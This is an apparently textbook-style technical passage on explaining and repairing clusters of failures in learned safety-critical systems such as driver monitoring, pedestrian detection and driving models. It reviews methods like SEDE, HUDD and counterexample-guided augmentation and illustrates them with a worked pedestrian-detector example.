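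Failures in a cluster can share conditions that didn't cause them. In F1 to F4, the sun is at 4 to 6 degrees, the pedestrian is 21 to 24 metres away, and rain is at most 0.2, but only the sun affects the detector. The distances and rain levels are similar because the search happened to stay near one value of each. Clustering by similarity adds to the problem because it always produces groups whose members have a lot in common.

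### From failing photographs to rules with SEDE

Recorded photographs have no test parameters from which to build a statement. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, present SEDE, a method that recreates photographed failures in a simulator and describes them by the simulator's settings. It starts from the heatmap clusters that HUDD forms, and treats each cluster as follows:

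1. Generate 25 varied simulator images that belong to the cluster, using a genetic algorithm called PaiR.
2. For each of these, search for a similar image in the cluster that the network gets wrong.
3. For each failing image, search for a similar one that the network gets right. This image may lie outside the cluster.
4. Learn rules that separate the failing images from the passing ones by their simulator settings.

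PaiR has to get images into the cluster and then make them differ. Let r be the distance between a new image's heatmap and that of the cluster's most central image, divided by the cluster's radius, so that r is at most 1 inside the cluster. Let d be the distance in simulator settings to the nearest other image in the set, on a scale from 0 to 1. PaiR gives each image this score and tries to lower it:

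r if r is greater than 1, and 1 − d otherwise

An image outside the cluster with an r of 1.3 scores 1.3. Two images inside it with d values of 0.2 and 0.6 score 0.8 and 0.4, so the one that differs more from its neighbours does better. (The printed formula for d is the cosine of the angle between two lists of settings, which is largest for similar images. The accompanying text implies the opposite.)

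In each round, PaiR creates new images by recombining and altering the ones it has. While any of its 25 images lies outside the cluster, PaiR replaces the worst one with a new image if the new image is better. Once all 25 are inside, a better new image can replace only the one it most resembles, which stops the set from filling up with copies.

The images need to be varied because the rules can only be as general as the images they are learned from. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a search that gets stuck on blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees. A rule learned from those images could mention eye colour even if eye colour had no effect on the failures.

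SEDE was tested on three driver-monitoring networks, two that classify head pose and one that locates 27 points on the face. PaiR produced images for 27 of the 31 clusters. Plain NSGA-II did so for 23, but its images were nearly identical to each other. For the facial-points network, the average distance between them was 0.004, compared with 0.211 for PaiR. The modified NSGA-II from DeepJanus did almost as well as PaiR, producing images for 26 clusters.

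The second and third searches produce pairs of similar images on either side of the boundary, which is what the rule learner needs. The learner, PART, builds a partial decision tree, keeps the branch that covers the most images as a rule, removes those images, and starts again on the rest. The resulting rules apply in order. In one example for head pose, they were:

1. If the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, the network is wrong.
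2. Otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34 degrees, the network is right.
3. Otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30, the network is wrong.
4. Otherwise, if it is tilted 60 degrees or less, the network is right.
5. Otherwise, the network is wrong.

These rules can be shortened: the network is wrong if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned between 13.34 and 50.34 degrees and tilted more than 60. The 30-degree limit in the third rule has no effect, because the fifth rule covers the cases below it. A boundary drawn from about 25 pairs of images also can't be as precise as the decimals suggest.

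PART leaves out any setting that does not help distinguish failing images from passing ones. In the example, people in both the failing and passing images were looking up by more than 10 degrees, because SEDE had deliberately made the passing images similar to the failing ones. SEDE therefore adds the range of every omitted setting to the rule. This can restore a condition necessary for the failure, but it can also add a lamp position that the images share by chance. An engineer should keep the added ranges separate from those PART selected and treat the added ones as untested.

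### What SEDE's rules explained

Fahmy and colleagues tested each rule by generating 500 new simulator images that satisfied it and comparing the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulator images.

| Network | Clusters | Clusters with a rule | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy inside the rules | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 10 | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 59.8% |
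| Head pose, detailed simulator | 11 | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 50.4% |
| Facial points | 10 | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 30.0% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower on images that matched the rule. But some rules are much more useful than others. The network fails on 93.8% of images that match the best head-pose rule, so that rule almost fully describes when the network fails. It fails on 20.2% of images that match the weakest, compared with 13.0% of random images. That rule identifies images at higher risk, but which of them fail must depend on something not in the rule.

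Five clusters got no rule. For four of them, all on the simpler simulator, PaiR could not produce any images in the cluster. For the fifth, SEDE found images in the cluster but none that made the network fail. Fahmy and colleagues suspect the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

The clusters came from photographs, but the accuracy test used only simulated images, and the networks perform differently on the two. The facial-points network was right on 80% of the test photographs and 43% of the simulated images. The head-pose networks were right on about half of the photographs and more than 85% of the simulated images. A rule can therefore describe real failures on simulated images without explaining the failures on the photographs it came from. The head-pose photographs also show only one person, so anything unusual about that person's face is common to every failure. Retraining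 on images generated from the rules improved accuracy on photographs, which is indirect evidence that the rules captured something relevant.

SEDE is also slow. The three searches for a cluster took about 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 with the detailed one. A tester whose failures already come from a simulator can skip most of this work and apply a rule learner to the recorded test parameters, if there are enough failing and passing runs.

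### Decision trees and rules about time

A decision tree sorts runs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it is a candidate condition. For the pedestrian detector, a tree might first check whether the sun is below 10 degrees. If so, it predicts a miss. If not, it checks whether rain is above 0.7, and then whether the pedestrian is more than 40 metres away.

The path for distant rain then reads "sun at 10 degrees or higher, rain above 0.7, and distance above 40 metres". The sun condition is there only because the tree had already split off the low-sun cases, but an engineer could take it to mean that rain failures need a high sun. PART's ordered rules have the same drawback. The tester can remove each condition in turn and check on new tests whether the failure rate drops. Here, removing the rain or distance condition lowers the rate, but removing the sun condition does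 not.

An ordinary tree works poorly when the failure unfolds over time. It treats each measurement at each second as a separate variable, so a car that brakes at second 12 and one that brakes at second 15 seem to have little in common. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, replaced the tree's simple thresholds with formulas in temporal logic. Two operators do most of the work: F means "at some point", and G means "at all times". For example:

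F(advisory active ∧ vertical rate < 2)

A triggering condition can be written as a formula. For example, one formula is true if, at any time, an advisory (an instruction to the pilot) is active while the vertical rate is below 2. A grammar defines which formulas are allowed, so the program never compares a heading with a climb rate. The program then uses a table of phrases to translate each formula into English.

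At each branch, a genetic algorithm searches the grammar for the formula with the lowest score:

w₁ × (impurity of the two resulting groups) + w₂ × (size of the formula)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between accuracy and readability. If a share p of the runs in a group are failures, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all its runs have the same outcome.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft using a prototype of ACAS X. Of these encounters, 863 ended in a near mid-air collision. The data for each encounter covered 77 variables over 50 seconds. The method's trees classified 95.9% of the encounters held back from training correctly, compared with 93.8% for ordinary decision trees. Labelling every encounter safe would be right 91.4% of the time, so the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is more informative.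 It was 0.878 for the method's trees and 0.804 for ordinary ones.

One tree sorted the near collisions into six categories. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude early on, the system issued no advisory because the aircraft seemed to be separating, and they then turned back towards each other. In another, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory, so following it brought them closer together. Both descriptions are specific enough for a developer to investigate. In a third category, one aircraft manoeuvred so violently just before the near collision that Lee and colleagues doubt any reasonable system could have prevented it.

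That third category contained only two encounters. The published score adds the impurities of the two groups without weighting them by size, which favours small, pure groups. Splitting off two near collisions gives an impurity of 0.16. A formula that matches 800 of the 863 near collisions, along with 400 safe encounters, gives a worse impurity of 0.46, although it matches far more of the near collisions. A tester can avoid this bias by weighting each group by its size.

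The variables also included the collision-avoidance system's own outputs. A formula about a late change of advisory can predict near collisions very well, but it describes the system's response rather than its cause. To state a triggering condition, the tester should limit the grammar to variables outside the system under test. *Dynasto*'s event codes suit this purpose because most describe the adversary's movements.

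### Labels written by language models

Rules can only refer to recorded variables, but a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can describe anything visible in a recording. This makes it attractive for failures that nobody has measured in detail. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses such a model to write a likely cause for each run, based on dissimilar frames from around the moment of failure. A language model then groups these causes and names the groups. The pipeline repeats the grouping several times with differently worded instructions, merges the results into one list of categories, and assigns each run to a category.

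The pipeline was tested on RoboFail, a set of robot failures in kitchen tasks for which experts had defined eight categories. Precision here is the average similarity between each discovered category and the closest expert category. Coverage is the average similarity between each expert category and the closest discovered one. The merged list scored 0.92 for precision and 1.0 for coverage, while single runs averaged 0.82 and 0.90. A standard topic-modelling program with summaries by a language model scored 0.875 on both.

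These scores compare the categories' names and descriptions, so they can be high even if many runs have the wrong explanation. When Gupta and colleagues measured the explanations separately, they found that these matched the experts' reasons in 76% of the simulated failures but only 57% of those on real robots. A list of categories can therefore be complete while the number of failures in each is unreliable. The same language model formed the categories and judged their similarity to the experts' list, so its scores may be biased towards its own wording. Newer models probably explain more failures correctly than the 2025 ones in this study, but Gupta and colleagues' warning about plausible, incorrect explanations still applies.

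Some labels are closer to triggering conditions than others. For 1,500 dashcam recordings of crashes and near misses, the pipeline produced categories such as rear-end collisions and unsafe cut-ins. These describe what happened, but an engineer would still need to know when a driving system keeps too short a distance. For an indoor robot that navigates by camera, the categories included glass doors, featureless walls and thin protruding objects. These are observable conditions, and some match failure types that researchers had already identified by hand. But "thin" has no defined cutoff, and the label does not include how often the robot passes thin objects safely.

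A label can be more precise if the scenario began as text. In the framework by Hodge and colleagues, a language model writes each scenario and a detailed description of it before the simulation runs. The descriptions record the intended layout, so the researchers can look for themes that recur within a cluster without having to infer the layout from video.

### What people see in a group of failures

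A person looking at a cluster faces the same risk as a language model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked whether people's descriptions of failure groups are true. The study used a network that detects objects such as trains and broccoli in photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced groups of similar images with many errors, and a baseline picked errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, described where the network did badly.

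Johnson and colleagues then searched for other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of that object in general. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those 136 descriptions were correct.

| Source of the group | Images that fitted the description (of 20) | Correct descriptions |
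|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors and so pick an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the network misses 15% of all stop signs, and also 15% of those in snow. Among 200 snowy signs there are 30 misses, and an algorithm can gather 20 of them into a group. The description "stop signs in snow" will fit every image in the group, but it will be wrong as a triggering condition because snow doesn't make the network more likely to miss a sign.

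People also disagree about what they see. Three students described each group, and for the groups from the two algorithms, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time and three different ones 30% of the time. Asking several people is therefore an easy way to collect candidates for testing, but one person's description should not be used in a safety analysis without being tested first. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people counter-evidence, such as snowy signs that the network detects.

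Tools that explain a network's errors do not settle what triggers a cluster of failures either. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compared low-level explanations, which highlight the pixels or words that most influenced the output, with high-level ones, which place an input on a feature map such as DeepHyperion's. The study grouped the same failing inputs by each kind of explanation and measured how closely the groups matched.

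Their measure is lenient because one method can split the other's groups into small pieces without penalty. It averages how mixed each group from one method is under the other method's grouping, repeats this in the other direction, and keeps the higher score. Even so, the two kinds of explanation grouped the failures differently. A tester who starts from pixels would therefore write different conditions from one who starts from features. In 48 questionnaires, software engineering experts found none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases.

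An older crowd study, *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), had more favourable results. Workers gave 5,971 answers about images of features linked to a network's failures. When asked which type of image was most useful, they answered "none" only 7% of the time. But both studies asked whether an explanation seemed helpful. Johnson and colleagues checked whether the resulting belief was true, and people's impression of a good match did not predict whether it was.

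### Testing "sun below 10 degrees"

In a simulator, the tester can check a proposed condition by changing only the factor it names. For the glare cluster, the tester raises the sun to 45 degrees in F1 to F4, leaving the distance and rain unchanged, and all four tests pass. Lowering the sun to 5 degrees in tests that originally passed makes the detector miss the pedestrian. The other shared features, distance and rain, do not belong in the statement because F1 still fails when the tester moves the pedestrian to 55 metres or raises the rain to 0.6.

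To find the boundary, the tester repeatedly halves the interval between a failing and a passing elevation. F1 fails at 4 degrees and passes at 45. Further runs pass at 24.5 and 14.3, fail at 9.1, pass at 11.7 and 10.4, and fail at 9.8. These six runs narrow the boundary to between 9.8 and 10.4 degrees. If the simulator's results vary, each elevation needs several runs. The tester should also repeat the procedure from other starting scenes, since the boundary may change with the distance or the rain.

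Changing a factor in only one failing test can mislead. Suppose the test has the sun at 4 degrees, the pedestrian at 58 metres and rain of 0.9. Raising the sun does not repair the failure, because rain also causes a miss when the pedestrian is distant. A tester who tried only this case would wrongly conclude that the sun was irrelevant. If changing the named factor doesn't repair a failure, a second condition may be present, and the tester should repeat the change in a scene without it.

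These checks show that low sun causes failures in the scenes tried. To find out how well the statement describes failures in general, the tester draws new cases that were not used to form it. The tester then measures precision, the share of cases meeting the condition that fail, and recall, the share of all failures that meet the condition. The table gives both for several statements that F1 to F4 could suggest, with cases drawn evenly from the three parameter ranges. Overall, 21.8% of such cases fail.

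| Statement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sun below 10 degrees | 100% | 51% |
| Sun below 6 degrees | 100% | 31% |
| Sun below 20 degrees | 56% | 57% |
| Rain of 0.2 or less | 11% | 10% |
| Sun at 4 to 6 degrees, distance 21 to 24 m, rain 0.2 or less | 100% | 0.1% |

Every member of the cluster fits "rain of 0.2 or less", but cases that meet this condition fail only half as often as cases in general. The condition in the last row lists everything the members share. Every case that meets it fails, but it is almost useless because it leaves out nearly all the failures.

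If the tester runs 100 cases inside the condition "sun below 10 degrees" and 100 outside, all 100 inside fail, along with about 12 outside. With 100 failures out of 100, the tester can be 95% confident that the true precision is at least 97%. It would be a mistake to calculate the recall as 100 / 112, or 89%, because the condition covers only a ninth of the parameter space but received half of the tests. Let w be the share of all cases that lie inside the condition, and let a and b be the failure rates inside and outside it:

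recall = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

With w = 0.111, a = 1 and b = 0.12, the recall is 51%. For driving in operation, w is 0.008 and b is about 0.002, so the recall is 80%. A value of b this low is hard to measure. A random sample of 100 situations outside the condition has an 82% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tester would wrongly conclude that the condition explains every failure. A guided search outside the condition is a better way to check for other failures, although it can't measure their rate.

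The statement can be correct even if its recall is below 100%. The failures it doesn't cover may have a different cause, as they do here, and the tester can examine them as a separate cluster. But if those failures also disappear when the glare is removed, the statement is too narrow. This could happen, for example, if a higher sun also causes glare by reflecting off a wet road.

### Several factors at once

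Changing one factor at a time can miss a condition that needs two. Suppose the tester starts from a passing scene with the sun at 50 degrees, and changes the rain, the distance, or both:

| | Rain 0.1 | Rain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 20 m | Detected | Detected |
| Pedestrian at 48 m | Detected | Missed |

Increasing the rain or the distance alone doesn't cause a failure, so a tester who changed them separately would miss it. It works better to start from the failing test and reduce one factor at a time. Reducing either the rain or the distance makes the test pass, which shows that both are needed. This takes one run per factor, whereas trying every combination of ten two-valued factors takes 1,024 runs. Hodge and colleagues note a similar case for robots, where an obstacle may be hazardous only if other obstacles are in particular places.

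Many of SEDE's clusters may involve several factors. In 20 of the 26 clusters with rules, at least a quarter of the simulator settings varied less than half as much as in random images. Fahmy and colleagues take this as a sign that a particular combination of settings causes the failure. But SEDE builds the images in a cluster to resemble one another, and this alone may explain why some settings varied less. Resetting those settings one at a time in the failing images would show which ones matter.

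A boundary can also depend on what the vehicle is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added random noise at four strengths to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a planned path and a written explanation. For each manoeuvre, they looked for the strongest noise at which the path's average error stayed within 15% of its normal value.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Strongest tolerated noise | 95% interval |
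|---|---|---|---|
| Moving slightly to the right | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 |

The limit for all manoeuvres together was a noise level of 50, which may be too strict at intersections and too lenient for precise sideways movements. The evidence for these differences is weak, because the intervals overlap and 70 was the strongest noise tested. The overall limit is also uncertain. On the clips with a labelled manoeuvre, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 metres, and the limit would have been 70 instead of 50 if that error had been 5 millimetres smaller, at the permitted 2.209. A stated boundary should therefore include its uncertainty. An engineer would also have to translate the noise level into something observable, such as how dark the road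 is.

Noise tolerance did not indicate how severe the failures were. Of the runs in which a disturbance changed the model's explanation, 11.8% at stop signals were in the two groups with the largest path changes, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. A safety analysis therefore needs each condition's severity as well as its boundary and frequency.

### Conditions that the simulator cannot express

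A rule about simulator settings can't include a condition that the simulator has no setting for. For example, if the simulator always placed the sun directly in front of the camera, the rule "sun below 10 degrees" would have perfect precision in the tests. On the road, the sun is often behind the car, where it causes no glare, so the rule would cover many harmless situations. More tests in that simulator couldn't reveal the mistake, because the sun's direction never changes.

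When the simulator lacks the factor that causes a failure, a rule can also name a correlated factor instead. Suppose earrings cause a network to fail, the simulator cannot draw them, and most people wearing them in the photographs had turned their heads to the left. A rule learner can then report only the head angle, and simulated images at that angle would mostly pass, as they do inside SEDE's weakest rules. Such a high pass rate is a reason to suspect that a factor is missing.

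The tester should record such a cluster as unexplained instead of accepting the nearest available rule. A label from a person or a vision-language model can suggest what the simulator is missing, and the developers can add it. If that is too difficult, the tester can vary it in the real world, for instance by photographing the same driver in the same pose with and without earrings.

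## Fixing a cluster and testing the fix

Once the tester has stated a condition under which the system fails, engineers can add training data, change the model or its sensors, add a check that runs while the car drives, restrict when and where the system operates, or accept the risk. The choice depends on why the system fails, how often the condition occurs and how much harm a failure causes.

### Choosing a remedy

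More training data is usually the first fix tried for a learned component, because it leaves the hardware and the rest of the software unchanged. It works only if the input still contains the information the network needs. A detector trained on few low-sun scenes may improve quickly with more of them, but more glare images won't help if low sun turns every pixel around the pedestrian white. Showing the failing images to people is an easy first test. If they can't find the pedestrian either, the camera is probably the limit, and a second sensor such as radar may be a better fix, although it adds cost to every car and can fail too.

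Fahmy and colleagues' heatmap method, HUDD, produced clusters that needed different fixes. Their network sorted eye images into eight gaze directions. Some clusters contained eyes looking close to the border between two directions, where more examples could help. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, which the network had no class for, so engineers would have to add one. A third came from unlikely face positions, so the simulator needed fixing.

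A runtime check detects trouble during the drive and responds, for example by slowing the car. Engineers can add one without retraining, so they can also use it while they work on a better repair. *ADReFT* (2025), which presents a method for correcting driving decisions as they are made, measures both the share of violations prevented and the amount of intervention. The second measure is necessary because a car that brakes constantly would avoid most collisions.

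Rejecting uncertain detections, as Patel and Jung did for LiDAR, has a similar drawback. When they counted single frames, thresholds carried over from another condition could keep wrong detections below 1%, but let through at most 29% of the correct ones. Rejection also can't recover a missed pedestrian, because it only removes detections.

A named condition is especially useful for a runtime check, since engineers need to know what to measure. For glare, the car can slow down whenever the sun is below 10 degrees. A check for distant pedestrians in heavy rain is harder, because a sensor can measure the rain but the car can't measure the distance to a pedestrian it has not detected. The check would have to respond to all heavy rain.

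Restricting the operating conditions has the same difficulty. A ban on automated driving with the sun below 10 degrees removes the glare failures immediately, and nobody has to show that a network has learned something. The ban excludes 0.8% of driving situations, and the car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control if the sun drops below the limit during a journey. For distant rain, the ban would have to cover all heavy rain, including the many situations in which the detector works.

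Accepting the risk can be reasonable if failures are rare or mild. In heavy rain, the detector still finds pedestrians up to 40 metres away. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay stops in about 38 metres, so a late detection may do no harm. At 80 km/h it needs about 84 metres. Engineers could therefore accept the failure and limit the speed in heavy rain, but only because they know that the detector works up to 40 metres.

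### Counterexample-guided augmentation

Retraining on failures found by a search has a fairly long history. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained a car detector on 1,500 synthetic road images. Its precision and recall were both about 98% on ordinary test images from the same generator. They then used four sampling methods to search for images on which either measure fell below 75%. For each method, they added 750 of these counterexamples to the training set and kept another 750 for testing.

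The table gives the average gain over all the counterexample test sets, in percentage points.

| Images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped or blurred training images | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random sampling | +14.4 | +14.6 |
| Counterexamples, evenly spread sampling | +16.1 | +14.6 |
| Counterexamples, random with a minimum distance between them | +15.0 | +14.3 |
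| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | +16.1 | +6.2 |

Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on areas where it has already found failures. Training on its less varied counterexamples improved the detector's precision as much as training on the others, but improved recall less than half as much, so the detector still missed more cars. Requiring a minimum distance between randomly sampled counterexamples made almost no difference, probably because they were already varied. These results support avoiding a concentrated training set, but not spending much effort on maximising variety. Some of the benefit may have come from adding new images, whether or not the detector failed on them, because the standard baseline reused old ones.

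Knowing what the failures had in common made the data easier to collect. Dreossi and colleagues found that certain unusual car models and cluttered backgrounds recurred in the counterexamples, so they restricted sampling to such features. This produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Adding 250 of the targeted images improved the detector about as much as adding 750 uniformly sampled ones. *VERIFAI* (2019) later included the method in a toolkit with samplers for both varied and similar counterexamples.

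### The retraining results of HUDD, SAFE and SEDE

HUDD and SAFE start from clusters of failing images and a pool of new, unlabelled ones. They select the new images closest to the clusters, and people label them. The network then trains further on these images and its original training set. HUDD also duplicates images from small clusters so that rare causes receive equal weight. The fairest baseline is to label the same number of images, chosen at random from the same pool.

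The next table combines the results for HUDD with those that Attaoui and colleagues report for SAFE. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Network | Test images | Original accuracy | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Simulated | 95.95% | −0.15 | +0.28 | +0.79 |
| Closed eyes | Simulated | 88.03% | +4.30 | +6.38 | +8.26 |
| Head pose | Simulated | 44.07% | +22.23 | +24.06 | +25.51 |
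| Facial points | Simulated | 44.99% | +28.84 | +30.24 | +34.18 |
| Traffic signs | Real | 81.65% | +11.08 | +11.38 | +11.82 |
| Eyeglasses | Real | 84.12% | +12.55 | +12.92 | +13.02 |

Random selection accounts for much of the largest gains. On the facial-point network, it produced 28.84 of HUDD's 30.24 points. The image pool for that network and the head-pose network contained two new simulated faces, and the original training set had only six, so almost any selection would have helped. Compared with random selection, choosing images by cluster added 0.3 to 2.1 points for HUDD and 0.5 to 5.3 for SAFE, but never more than 0.74 on the two networks tested with real images.

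SEDE generates new images rather than selecting existing ones. For each cluster with a rule, Fahmy and colleagues generated 50 simulator images that satisfied the rule, for a total of 350 to 500 per network. The simulator supplied the labels. They added these images to all the real training images and 5% of the original simulated ones. Both comparison methods added the same number of simulated images. They measured accuracy on real photographs.

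| Network | Original accuracy | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points | 80.06% | −2.65 | −0.11 | +6.07 |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.65% | −7.32 | −5.85 | +4.50 |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.03% | +4.54 | +9.62 | +18.65 |

The often-quoted gain of 18 points is the largest of three, and the other two are about 6 and 4.5. SEDE's advantage over random images is more consistent, at 9 to 14 points. Random images made two of the networks worse, so untargeted simulator images can harm a network. The network with the largest gain was still wrong on 30% of photographs.

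All three studies clustered failures from the same test set they later used to measure accuracy. They did not train on those images, but they chose new training data to resemble them, so accuracy might rise less on a different test set. In the SEDE experiment, the researchers also retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best test accuracy. Every method had this advantage, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute gains. All three studies also measured overall accuracy, which can rise even if accuracy on one cluster stays the same or falls.

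### Repairs of driving models in 2026

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, repaired models that turn camera images directly into driving plans. They targeted the case where a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. Their recordings contained no such event, so they rebuilt 140 real scenes in 3D and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. A rule-based driver supplied the correct behaviour.

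They divided the scenarios into four groups by how much time the car had before a collision when the pedestrian came into view. After each round of training, they measured each group's failure rate and generated new scenarios in proportion to it. If the four rates were 80%, 40%, 20% and 20%, for example, half of the new scenarios would go to the first group. Five rounds raised the collision-free rate on unseen scenes from 26.1% to 57.9% for the model AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for the model ReCogDrive.

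They also tested whether the failure rates needed updating. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% when they updated the rates after every round and 72.3% when they kept the rates from the first round. Equal shares for each group or random sampling gave about 69%. Directing data to the failing groups therefore helped, but much less than adding the new scenarios had.

The models learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, as the rule-based driver did, but their braking after the pedestrian appeared remained weak, which the collision-free rate did not show. The share of cases with adequate extra braking rose only from 9.0% to 11.5% for AutoVLA and from 4.5% to 18.5% for ReCogDrive. An engineer who wanted the models to react faster to visible pedestrians would have to treat the weak braking as a separate failure that had not been fixed.

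*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports a more complete success. Before and after fine-tuning with perturbed data, a driving model made three runs in each of five conditions: normal, wet ground, mud, sun and raindrops. It finished 4 of the 15 runs before fine-tuning and all 15 afterwards. However, with only three runs per condition, the failure rate in any one condition could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, so the runs do not show that the failures in that condition are gone.

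### How to judge a fix

Replaying the old counterexamples can show that a repair has failed, but passing them is only weak evidence that it worked. The network may have memorised them if the engineers used them for training, and they cover only the places where the search happened to stop. In the pedestrian example, a detector could pass F1 to F4 and still miss everyone more than 25 metres away in low sun.

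A system can even pass every counterexample by becoming useless. For example, a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, a third model, LAW, had a collision-free rate of 96.7% before any repair, mainly because it hardly moved. When they trained ReCogDrive without including matching pedestrian-free scenes, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress in pedestrian-free scenes fell from 66.9% to 22.4%.

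A fuller test has five steps:

1. **Held-out failures from the cluster.** Set some aside before the repair begins. Near-duplicates must stay on the same side of the split, or the test will contain copies of the training data. Luo and colleagues split their scenes by source recording for this reason.
2. **Fresh samples inside the condition.** Draw these from the whole range that the statement covers, not from around the old failures.
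3. **Passing cases nearby.** Include cases just outside the boundary and cases in which the correct response is to do nothing.
4. **All other clusters.** Run their known failures and the passing cases around them, since a repair can enlarge a different failure region.
5. **A new search from scratch.** Use the original budget and several random seeds, and do not start from the old failures.

The number of fresh samples depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate inside the condition is below α, the tester needs at least this many independent tests, all without a failure:

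n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives 299 tests for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Patel and Jung apply the same bound to whole recordings. Any failure raises the number required.

The fourth step matters because later repairs can undo earlier ones. Dreossi and colleagues repeated their search and retraining three times. All four models from the third round had lower precision and recall on the first round's held-out counterexamples than the model selected in the second round. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 98% or higher throughout, so testing on those images alone would have missed the decline. Luo and colleagues saw a smaller loss when they later taught ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs. Its collision-free rate with pedestrians fell from 76.5% to 73.3%.

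If the new search takes longer to find failures, they may have become rarer. Dreossi and colleagues needed about 6 hours to collect the first set of counterexamples, 14 for the second and 26 for the third, and they gave up on a fourth after more than 50 hours. They sampled uniformly at random, so the slowdown reflects rarer failures. With a guided search, the same slowdown could also mean that the search had become stuck.

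### Repairing the pedestrian detector

Suppose a longer search returns 60 glare failures, all with the sun at 4 to 6 degrees, and 20 distant-rain failures. The engineers retrain the detector on 40 of the glare failures and 2,000 newly generated low-sun images, then test it. They keep the rain light in all the glare tests so that the two failure regions do not mix.

| Tests | Number | Failures before | Failures after |
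|---|---|---|---|
| Glare failures used in retraining | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Held-out glare failures | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Fresh cases, sun below 10 degrees | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Nearby cases, sun at 10 to 15 degrees | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Known distant-rain failures | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nearby cases, rain 0.6 to 0.7, beyond 40 m | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The repaired detector passes all the held-out failures, but these cover the same narrow range of sun elevations as the training cases. On the fresh cases, it still fails when the sun is below 1 degree. The known rain failures give the same result before and after the repair, so they cannot show a change. Only the nearby cases show that rain failures now begin at 0.6 instead of 0.7.

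The new search then finds a third region of failures, where the sun is above 80 degrees and the pedestrian is less than 20 metres away. Neither cluster contained such a test. After inspecting the failures, the engineers suspect that the detector has come to rely on shadows, because every added image had a low sun and so a long shadow beside the pedestrian. With the sun overhead, there is almost no shadow. To check, they remove the shadows from some low-sun scenes, and the detector misses those pedestrians too.

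The engineers next estimate how often each failure would occur in operation:

| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.80% | 0.08% |
| Distant rain | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| Overhead sun, pedestrian within 20 m | 0% | 0.17% |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.60% |

The total has fallen by 40%, but misses at close range are the most dangerous, and every failure in the third region is at close range. If a fifth of glare failures involve a pedestrian within 20 metres, close misses have risen from 0.16% of situations to about 0.19%. The engineers should not release this version. They could add overhead-sun and heavy-rain images and vary the shadows, then repeat all five steps. They will need new cases to judge the second repair if they have used the fresh cases to guide it. Luo and colleagues used one set of scenes for decisions during training and held back another for the final result.

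### Simulator artefacts and transfer to the road

The shadow problem would be worse if the simulator drew shadows darker and sharper than real ones. The repair would then pass all the simulated glare tests but fail on the road, where haze often blurs shadows at sunset.

To guard against this in SEDE, Fahmy and colleagues suggest using at most about twice as many simulated images as real ones, since a network can otherwise learn features such as the overly regular faces that a simulator draws. The simulator's realism also seems to matter. For head pose, SEDE gained 18.65 points with the detailed simulator and 4.50 with the simpler one, although the original networks were about equally accurate on photographs. Dreossi and colleagues trained and tested only on synthetic images, so their gains don't measure performance on real roads.

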